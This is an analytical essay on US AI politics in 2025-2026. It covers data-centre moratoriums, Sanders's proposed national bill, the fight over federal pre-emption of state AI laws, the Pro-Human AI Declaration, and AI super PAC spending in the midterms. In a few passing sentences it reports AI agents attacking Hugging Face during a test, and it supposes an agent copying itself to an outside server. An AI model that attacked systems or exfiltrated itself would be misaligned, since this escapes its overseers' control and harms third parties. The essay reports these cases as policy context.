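So far, local pauses on data centers have delayed very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which checked the pauses against the records of individual projects. The firm expected delays to about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most pauses only stop new applications, so a developer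 with a permit can carry on. Michigan had 45 pauses but almost no planned capacity for them to affect.

Forecasts for later years are similar. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), written after the November elections, estimates that if pauses lasted another year, American capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a larger figure from Goldman Sachs, that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned centres. But developers announce far more than they build. Rystad expects only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027–2030 to open in that period. CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* reports that Goldman's outlook to 2027 had hardly changed by October.

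These figures are a poor guide to Sanders's bill, which is national and much stricter. Construction may not "commence or proceed" under the bill, so the bill would stop the half-built sites that local pauses don't affect.

A stricter moratorium gives companies more reason to build elsewhere. Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022. During that time Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to neighbouring countries, though some of that money might have gone there anyway. Projects also move within the United States. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that met opposition in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. The institute therefore wants a national moratorium.

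Some data centres can move more easily than others. A consultant quoted by Sunnucks expects those that handle American users' requests to stay nearby, and thinks those that train models are more likely to go abroad. This would be a bad result for people who fear loss of control, because training is the activity they most want to slow down and supervise.

Sanders's bill would deal with relocation by banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover union jobs and community vetoes as well as safety, so hardly any country would qualify. Purser also thinks that long export bans encourage countries such as China to make their own chips. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that if a company tried to escape American law altogether, the president could already block the necessary chips and money from leaving.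 But an American company can build in Malaysia and still be subject to American law.

Even if nobody evaded a data center moratorium, existing AI systems would keep running. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* predicts that developers would do more research with the computers they already had, so a one-year moratorium might delay frontier AI by only months. Developers could also improve their agents with better tools and instructions, which don't require new data centers.

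The translator's employer would keep the software that replaced her, though he might pay more for it. If computing power became scarce, higher prices could save some jobs by making automation less profitable. But The New Republic's *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* warns that only large firms could then afford AI, and Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) also predicts that a moratorium would concentrate wealth. A union might therefore welcome a price rise that worries anti-monopoly campaigners.

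The case for a moratorium is stronger when the harm comes from the data centre itself. Garofalo and Adelson, in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, want states to have time to decide on subsidies, electricity rates and how to consult communities. Those rules may matter more than the pause. Rystad expects requirements such as Virginia's to have the greater lasting effect. Virginia requires data centres to commit to 14 years of grid use and put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt.

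### Reporting, audits and whistleblowers

Campaigners with different concerns often want companies to disclose more. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, have proposed a bill to track jobs lost to AI. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recommends audits or reports on data centres. Sanders's bill would require quarterly figures on each centre's water and energy use, wages and permanent jobs. One agency could use the same inspectors and subpoena powers to collect this information and reports of fraud and escaped AI agents.

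The wording of such a rule determines how many concerns it serves. Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that an agent has copied itself to an outside server, that managers have switched off a fraud filter to save money, and that the sales team has promised a bank that it can dismiss 4,000 clerks. Purser wants to protect workers who notice dangers to public health or national security. Such a protection would probably cover the engineer if she reported the agent, might not if she reported the filter, and wouldn't if she reported the sales pitch. A broader law would help more people, but companies would have a stronger complaint that it exposed ordinary business plans.

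Audits are similar. A test of whether a model helps to make weapons won't reveal that a hiring tool rejects older applicants, because those rejections depend partly on how an employer uses the tool. Purser therefore adopts a recommendation from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to assess deployments as well as models. The timing of an audit also matters. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an audit just before release would have come too late.

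The American government has a voluntary safety review, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models, an omission MacCarthy (2026) criticises in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The White House adviser David Sacks opposes an approval agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicts long queues and an advantage for China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Long queues would be hardest on small developers, so compulsory audits could also concentrate power. Incident reports and whistleblower protections don't delay releases, so they are easier for people worried about monopoly to accept.

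### Does a pause suit everyone?

PauseAI US welcomes supporters whatever AI harm they fear most. It says they include artists worried about copyright, actors who want control over their likenesses, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes and people who fear extinction. The group argues that AI ethics and AI safety needn't compete, because both would benefit if companies stopped building more powerful models that nobody yet understands.

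This is true of harms that grow with a model's abilities. A better model could replace more workers, help more criminals and be harder to control. A pause that everyone observed would hold back all of these harms at once, which no other measure in the table does.

The argument is much weaker for harms from existing systems. An illustrator whose clients already use an image generator gains little from a ban on a better one. Employers are still learning to use the models they have, and could keep cutting jobs for years during a pause. Electricity use would also fall less than climate activists might hope. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that training used to dominate spending on computing, but that running models and continuing research appear to take a growing share.

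PauseAI US could fairly answer that its supporters are free to campaign for other laws as well. But if those laws are still needed, the pause is not a substitute for them, and a supporter with one free evening a week still has to choose between campaigning for the pause and campaigning for the other laws.

A partial pause could increase misuse. According to a comment on *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, if only the leading companies stopped, slower developers could catch up and release model weights that could help with bioterrorism. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* also predicted that a compulsory pause in the United States would immediately be challenged in court, partly on free-speech grounds.

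Supporters of a pause would also have to agree on when it should end. A safety researcher might want proof that people can control the next model, while an actor might be satisfied with a law on digital replicas. Organisers of a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 left out such details, which *Understanding AI* thinks helped them attract a larger crowd, but a legislature would have to specify them.

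### What gets traded away inside a bill

Sanders's moratorium would last until Congress had met all of his conditions. Congress would have to provide for federal approval of AI products, prevent job displacement, share AI companies' wealth, keep electricity bills from rising, protect the climate, give communities a veto, end subsidies and guarantee union jobs. Under these terms, Congress couldn't drop one group's demand in exchange for meeting another's. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

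Purser objects that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. If eight demands each independently had an even chance of passing, the chance of all eight passing would be 1 in 256. In a real legislature the chances aren't independent, because members trade votes. A union's allies might support a safety rule they would otherwise ignore. But a member who strongly opposes one demand has a reason to vote against the whole bill.

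The most distant harm may be the easiest to play down. Sanders's text would have reviewers consider threats to "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is a press release from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, and its summary of the bill refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability". This is weak evidence of a trade, since a press release isn't a statute and Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "existential harm" in the same release.

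New York is a clearer case because its legislature passed a moratorium in June 2026. Garofalo and Adelson report that the original proposal was for three years and the final bill for one. The final bill also required regulators to set new rates for data centres' power and water, and included requirements on labour and community feedback. Garofalo and Adelson don't say whether legislators gave up the two years in return for any of these provisions. But the result was much better for residents and unions, who could gain lasting rules, than for people who had supported the bill to slow AI down, who lost two of the three years and got no provisions on how AI systems behave.

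Governor Kathy Hochul then pre-empted the bill with her own order on 14 July. The state will deny permits to very large data centres until July 2027 unless they pass an environmental and economic review. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* describes the legislature's version as more definitive.

Maine's governor vetoed the legislature's moratorium on data centres because it didn't exempt one project that had strong local support, according to Brookings. If the moratorium's supporters had agreed to exempt that project, they might have won the first statewide moratorium in the country.

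## What happened when groups with different concerns campaigned together?

Legislators made the compromises in New York and Maine, but campaigners also compromise when they write a joint demand, because a union, a church and a group worried about extinction must all accept the wording. American groups wrote several joint demands in 2025 and 2026. They stopped one important measure in Congress and collected many signatures, but got almost nothing they wanted into national law.

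### The fight over state AI laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Much of the AI industry wanted one national standard instead of separate state ones, but Congress had none ready, so the clause would have removed the states' rules without replacing them.

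The clause's opponents had little else in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors sent another. Child-safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against imitating their voices, and civil rights groups wanted to keep Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. People worried about catastrophe wanted to save the bills on frontier models that California and New York were then considering. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both campaigned against the clause.

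The groups jointly demanded only that the Senate delete the clause. This didn't require them to agree on which state laws were good or what a national law should contain, and they never did.

The clause's backers came close to splitting its opponents. In late June, Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a milder version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Parents and musicians would have got much of what they wanted, while civil rights groups and people worried about frontier models would have got nothing. Critics said the exemptions were too weak to protect anybody, and Blackburn dropped the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause.

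That margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Cruz himself voted for deletion once he had lost, so at least some of the 99 would have accepted pre-emption in another form. But the clause was part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so its opponents couldn't stop it with a minority of 41 and succeeded only by winning over Republicans.

That autumn, Republican leaders again looked for a way to pass pre-emption, this time in the annual defence bill, but gave up for lack of support. In December Trump instead signed an executive order that threatened to deny federal money to states with the "most onerous and excessive laws" (Lissner, 2026, *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*). An executive order can't repeal a state's law, but a state might weaken its law to keep its funding. The White House then proposed a national framework for AI, the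 first part of which was about protecting children (Understanding AI). Like the offer to Blackburn, this gives the most popular concern something and may leave the others with fewer allies.

Congress still hadn't settled the question of pre-emption in November 2026. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes pre-emption as a key dispute between the political groups that spend money on AI.

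### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for building it.

The institute's press page, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists some of the initial signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. The statement's introduction mentioned several fears, from economic obsolescence and lost freedom to human extinction, so people could sign for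 different reasons. The statement is close to what Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement.

The statement contained no demands about existing AI. A company could comply fully while selling companion apps to ten-year-olds and screening software that rejects older applicants. The statement also didn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, a detail that would probably divide the signatories.

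More than 100,000 people eventually signed the statement, but no leading company stopped its work. The Pro-Human AI Declaration repeated its wording about five months later, and in September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. The bill might well have appeared without the statement, since the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company leaders came between the two.

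### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute gathered campaigners at a hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to write a longer list of demands. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. The meeting's page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists about 100 people, a dozen of whom worked for the institute. Others came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, PauseAI US, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, several churches, and groups founded by bereaved parents.

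The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its work on the future, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate similar meetings through their size and money. The institute had taken a different approach at a conference in 2017, where it produced 23 principles for AI research. Their endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all now run companies competing to build the most powerful systems. Excluding companies this time meant that their representatives could not weaken the text, but also that they could not commit to following it.

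People at the meeting agreed surprisingly fast. According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved of even the least popular position in the Declaration. That is weak evidence of agreement among the wider public, or even among campaigners in general, because the institute chose whom to invite and people who thought the idea was misguided could decline to attend.

The institute published the Declaration on 4 March. Its themes are human control over AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of childhood and relationships, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Dawn reports 34 principles under these five headings, while the institute's press release lists 33. The counts probably differ because a principle on companies' honesty about what their systems can do appears twice on the meeting's page but only once in the published text.

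The table sorts the 33 published principles by subject because the headings don't show how much of the text addresses each concern. Several principles could go in more than one row.

| Main subject | Number of principles | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' honesty, liability and duties | 8 | Executives can face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm |
| Loss of control | 7 | No systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
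| Users' minds and relationships | 6 | Tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts |
| Concentrated power and wealth | 5 | No government bailouts for AI companies |
| Liberty and privacy | 3 | A right to delete personal data from training sets |
| Children | 2 | No exploiting children's emotional attachment |
| Other | 2 | No legal personhood for AI |

More principles address loss of control than any other single danger, and they come first. Two principles are only about children, who would also benefit from several others, such as the tests for suicidal thoughts. Most of one theme is about power, and so is a rule against companies having undue influence over their regulators.

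The Declaration's principles barely cover jobs. One calls for democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work, and another for wide sharing of the prosperity AI creates. None mentions redundancy, retraining or collective bargaining. The preamble does warn that AI will replace humans "in most jobs", but the institute's own edition of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* credits the preamble to the institute and has the signatories agree "with the spirit" of the principles. People at the meeting did discuss labour displacement, the decline of manufacturing, and unions as a counterweight to the companies, according to a participant's account, *Keep the Future Human* (Richardson).

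The range of signatories was the Declaration's main achievement. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America signed alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders, Bannon and Beck. Meredith Whittaker, a critic who gained followers during the 2023 quarrel over extinction, also endorsed it, as did Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had warned of extinction. The current version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

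Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that her union could have campaigned on its own for child safety, but that legislators would be more nervous if they heard the same demand from several unions, religious groups and some of their own political allies. On this account, the Declaration was meant to frighten politicians by showing them that its signatories agreed.

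Signing commits people to little, however. Mustafa Suleyman, a prominent later signatory, had announced a team at Microsoft in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". The Declaration would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Suleyman may sincerely support that condition, but signing hasn't obliged him to stop the project.

The Future of Life Institute also polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until experts agree it is safe and the public supports it, while 9% disagreed. Like most polls on AI harms, this poll let people support every principle without choosing between them.

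In the same period the institute launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute could raise voters' concern about AI but couldn't support candidates. According to Dawn, leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as "AI doomerism" that would help China.

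### A permanent coalition and a narrower one

Unlike a joint statement, a continuing campaign needs staff. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which the Future of Life Institute co-founded, has a chief executive and more than 50 member organisations on four continents. It plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages, build demand for better products, and help countries other than the United States and China work together. It also wants to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Its members may disagree about "open", since some people in AI safety want to restrict the release of model weights.

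The coalition's steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila, the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. No union, church or parents' group has a seat, although these groups made the Declaration politically striking and have the most members. They therefore have the least formal say in what the coalition does next.

The Alliance for a Better Future is much narrower. Fox News reports that it launched with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children and driven some of them towards suicide. Its policy council comes from American conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the American Principles Project and the Institute for Family Studies, which also signed the Declaration. The Alliance expected to spend at least eight figures in its first year, more than the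 Future of Life Institute's advertising budget for the five states.

The alliance wants to protect children, workers and creators, and its chief executive, Janet Kelly, says that great AI and "American values" are compatible. In the Fox News account, it asks for neither a ban on superintelligence nor a halt to data centres, so it avoids the arguments about extinction and water that cause problems in broader alliances. A Republican legislator can also agree with it without allying with Sanders. But it has nothing obvious to offer a civil rights group, and it would have less reason to keep fighting pre-emption if Congress exempted child-safety laws.

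### Neighbours, unions and people who fear extinction

Opponents of data centres have built the most popular of these campaigns, mostly from the bottom up. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. More than 100 spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Understanding AI quotes an organiser who described the crowd as everyone from goths to "grandmas with walkers". In November the township paused data-centre development for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

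Nearly two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water. Understanding AI cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap, which found that local opposition led to the cancellation of more than 25 projects across the country in 2025. Developers cancelled 40% of the projects that met opposition, though some of the cancelled projects would probably have failed anyway. The residents wanted one building stopped, a demand that left out nearly everything other campaigners care about, and some stopped campaigning once they had won. Few people have protested against the factories that make equipment for data centres.

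Sanders has tried to join this anger to other worries about AI. His proposed national moratorium would immediately give residents the pause they want and keep it in place until Congress had dealt with jobs, safety and other concerns. Lissner notes that fellow progressives declined to support the idea in January 2026. In March, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it as a bill, and by June Food & Water Watch had gathered more than 500 groups to support a halt.

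These allies disagree about what the danger is. Some of them think warnings of extinction are industry hype, while some people in AI safety think the campaign greatly exaggerates how much water data centres use. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labour and AI, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating" to parts of the labour left. After PauseAI and a left-wing group called Pull the Plug held a joint protest in London in February 2026, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, complained that most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies. He accepted that groups with deep disagreements should work together, but didn't feel that the other group was cooperating with him.

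Disagreement like this need not hurt a petition, but in elections it can lead people who all want stricter rules for AI to back rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the sitting congresswoman, Valerie Foushee. A political group that campaigns for AI safety, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee, who won narrowly. In San Francisco, the safety camp favoured Scott Wiener, who wrote the frontier-model bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. His opponent was Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

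### Industry money and the November 2026 elections

Much of this spending came from super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the group copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a very large fund, punishing a few opponents and giving money to allies in both parties. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

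The side that wants regulation also has industry money. Carson's network, Public First, gets part of its funding from Anthropic. The network spent more than $63 million on the elections, against at least $54 million by Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. By contrast, the alliance that shut companies out of its meeting couldn't back candidates.

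Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, lost a congressional primary in the state. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The victory then hurt Leading the Future, as many of OpenAI's employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

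Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes industry groups becoming more cautious as voters turned against AI. According to his analysis of federal records, relayed by HR NEWS, the two largest AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. AI super PACs made their biggest general-election bet in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

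Most of the candidates backed by each network won, including 41 of Leading the Future's 48 and 10 of Public First's 17. But a win rate mostly shows how cautiously a group chose its races, and many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, White (2026) found that the main crypto super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

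*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress and that data centres were an issue in several important races. Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio, both campaigned on voters' unease about data centres (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

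This is easy to overstate, because the whole country was moving towards the Democrats, including places where nobody was planning a data centre. HR NEWS also cites polls in which voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote. People who dislike AI can vote for a candidate who shares that view because of another issue, such as the price of groceries.

Winning candidates don't always support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal AI guardrails.

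### Signatures, votes and laws

The results look very different depending on whether one counts names, votes or rules that somebody must obey.

| Campaign | Signatures | Votes | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the ban on state AI laws | 40 attorneys general, 17 governors | 99–1 in the Senate | No new law; state laws stayed in force |
| Superintelligence statement | More than 100,000 people | None on the statement | None |
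| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 908 people, 313 organisations | None on the text | None |
| Data-centre opposition | More than 500 groups | 43 cities voted for restrictions in November 2026 | Local limits; no national moratorium |

The campaign that won the most important vote had the fewest signatures, and the campaign with the most signatures did not win any vote. Signatures matter when the signers have power over the decision-makers. For example, a Republican senator has good reason to listen to his own state's Republican governor.

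Academic research on a wider range of disputes partly supports this. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 cases, excluding manifestos, in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI systems. The factors that shaped the results included alliances, public visibility, how tangible the harm was, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and whether the institution had an alternative to the disputed system. For example, British students could each see the harm in their own exam results, and they forced the government to withdraw the algorithm that had set their grades.

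Pi and colleagues also found that success was often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to treat putting a promised change into practice as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. The fight over state laws fits this pattern well. But they selected well-documented cases, so their study can't show how much an alliance improves the odds of success.

### Is it easier to block than to pass?

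The American record suggests that groups with different concerns find it easier to block things together than to pass ambitious measures. They defeated pre-emption in the Senate, kept it out of the defence bill, and have stopped many individual data centres. When similar groups have tried to pass something ambitious, they have usually lost or accepted less. SAG-AFTRA joined AI safety groups in endorsing Wiener's unsuccessful bill in 2024, and New York's campaigners for a data-centre moratorium settled for the governor's order.

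An alliance needs less agreement to block a law than to write one. Musicians and people who fear extinction could both oppose federal pre-emption of state laws without taking a position on each other's bills. To write a national law, they would have to agree on which companies it covered, who enforced it, and whether it should override state laws after all.

But American institutions favour anyone trying to block something, with or without allies. A federal law normally needs the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a single well-funded lobby can block it as well as a broad alliance can, by defeating it at any one stage. After the elections, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need those 60 votes. In towns, by contrast, one council can refuse a permit by itself, which may explain the data-centre campaign's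 success better than the campaign's diversity does.

The clearest national legislative success was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which dealt with a single harm, the publication of intimate images without consent. It passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and members could vote for it without accepting any particular theory of AI.

After November, campaigners have a new option short of a law. The majority party controls congressional committees, which can hold hearings and demand documents without 60 votes in the Senate or the president's consent. Senator Ed Markey has promised to send many subpoenas to the heads of technology companies. Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants to make protection from "AI billionaires" a priority. Days before the elections, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies. Opposing such bailouts is also one of the Declaration's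 principles. The resolution is nonbinding but would put members of Congress on record.

### Which concerns lost ground inside the alliances?

Discrimination is the most obvious omission. None of the Declaration's 33 principles mentions bias, race, sex, disability or fairness in hiring and lending, which were central to the ethics side's case in 2023. Richardson's account shows that participants discussed software that makes decisions about employment and loans. Some of the principles would help people rejected by such software, for instance by making it possible to find out why a system caused harm, but the text barely refers to them. The organisers had a reason to avoid the subject, since American conservatives and progressives disagree far more about discrimination law than about chatbots for children. Nobody has said publicly that this is why it is missing.

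The principles also leave out the environment, although data centres had by then become the most popular grievance against AI. They bar AI that can control weapons of mass destruction but do not cover autonomous weapons in general, even though Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's programme, told Nguyen that people at the meeting quickly agreed on keeping humans involved in their use.

The Declaration's principles address existential risk without using the word "extinction". They would prohibit superintelligence and systems that improve themselves, which goes further than the 2023 extinction statement. People who fear extinction probably gained more from the Declaration than anyone else, and their institute sent the invitations. They would have found the opposite in Howell, where the township stopped a data centre and the argument was mainly about water.

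None of this proves that an alliance made its members care less about what the joint text left out. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose head of analytics is on the list for New Orleans, can still sue over biased software without contradicting the Declaration. The risk is that politicians treat the joint text as a complete list of concerns and assume that whatever is missing matters less.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute guarded against that by publishing its own supplement on the day the Declaration appeared. The supplement supported the spirit of the principles and added that work "must be central" to any debate about AI policy. It listed eight demands, the first for stronger labour rights and collective bargaining. Others covered copyright, training, civil rights, and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

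## Should a campaign broaden its concerns or keep to one?

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute could back a broad declaration and still publish its own list because unions have millions of members who will care about work whatever a coalition decides. Groups that fear extinction have far fewer members. These groups have argued the most about whether to take up other harms, so most of the published reasoning on that question is about them.

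People who recommend "broadening" a campaign may mean quite different things:

| What a campaign adds | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters with other reasons | PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants a pause, whatever harm they fear | They may want different kinds of pause |
| Messages about other AI harms | A group worried about extinction opens with jobs | The audience may feel misled |
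| Demands about other AI harms | Sanders's data-centre bill also covers jobs, wealth and electricity bills | Legislators may meet the popular demands and drop the rest |
| Causes unrelated to AI | A safety researcher campaigns on housing policy | People who disagree about housing stop listening |

### The case for breadth

Fear of extinction brings few people to protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Extinction also came last in the message tests.

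Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the people a problem harms most will fight it hardest, and that they have power as workers, customers and voters that AI researchers lack. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless of who takes part, and that the organised groups that do will shape the law. So if people who fear extinction stay out of politics, the law won't address their concerns.

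Transformer describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and the eldest child wants to leave college for a construction job. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, thinks safety advocates should seek out people with worries like these. His own main fear is extinction, and he calls the other concerns "side roads" to the same destination.

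The claim about numbers is well supported, but small groups can have influence without mass support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Policies won by insiders can also be reversed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) lists President Biden's executive order among the successes of quiet advocacy, but President Trump revoked it after 15 months. Public support may matter more for keeping a policy in place than for getting it adopted.

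Joining a coalition doesn't guarantee influence either. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have more supporters and stronger lobbies.

There is also some doubt that everyday grievances will mobilise people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries that tested competing political narratives about AI's economic effects. The narratives changed which policies people preferred but made them less likely to take political action. In the British message test, however, many participants signed a petition. The results may differ because the British participants read about harms, while the others read political arguments about who should pay for them.

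### Leicht's case against building a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank who writes about AI politics, agrees that concern about extinction alone won't attract enough people to form a movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues against building one, on the grounds that organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and that these would end up determining the movement's goals.

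He thinks people join a movement for a vague idea and a few specific demands, then judge its success by those demands, so changing them feels like betrayal. But useful safety rules depend on technical facts that keep changing. A movement founded to demand a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would now have an unworkable demand. More adaptable measures, such as transparency rules, are too dull to mobilize many people.

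Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody can see whether fewer people die. A campaign to prevent extinction has no such visible measure of success, and some apparent victories might even make extinction more likely, for example if a company stopped selling a dangerous model but kept using it internally. The campaign's leaders would therefore struggle to justify a change of course, and easier, more popular causes would take over. Leicht calls this movement capture, though Megan Ming Francis used the term for pressure from funders.

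Leicht's historical example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different motives behind one demand, but those supporters didn't move to another cause, and the UK Independence Party faded after the referendum. The example is weaker now because Nigel Farage later rebuilt much of that support in Reform UK, which made immigration its main issue and led British polls for much of 2025. Movements can evidently change their demands. But Farage's voters already cared about immigration, so their shift offers little reassurance to a campaign whose supporters would have to take up new concerns as machine learning changes.

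American politics in 2026 partly tested Leicht's prediction. Food & Water Watch took up superintelligence, and Sanders followed his broad data-centre bill with a separate one to ban superintelligence. Concern about extinction thus gained support among people with other priorities. But this happened after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and company leaders had asked for a slowdown, and without such events the popular causes might have won.

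Leicht also worries that organised support looks bought. He believes the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025 because senators thought the opposition was genuine. A few thousand activists matter to a senator mainly as evidence of what millions of voters feel, and they are weaker evidence if donors recruited and coached them. This is a real drawback, but it applies to almost every funded campaign, and a bereaved mother's testimony is no less true if a foundation paid for her flight.

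*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026) replies that an anti-AI movement is forming whether Leicht likes it or not, so safety advocates should help steer it. Leicht answered in the comments that he also expects the movement, but fears that safety advocates will manage to tie their cause to it but lack the influence to decide what it asks for.

The disagreement depends on how exact a policy has to be. Some people who fear extinction would welcome any slowdown, even a crude one. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), argues that a pause in the United States alone would be worse than none, because development would restart elsewhere, where American voters have no influence. He expects legislators facing an election to pass the domestic part and leave the international treaty for later. Sanders's data-centre bill included export controls, but it never got far enough for anyone to bargain them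 away. New York's moratorium did reach the bargaining stage, and the people who wanted to slow AI down lost more there than their allies did.

### Several narrow organisations

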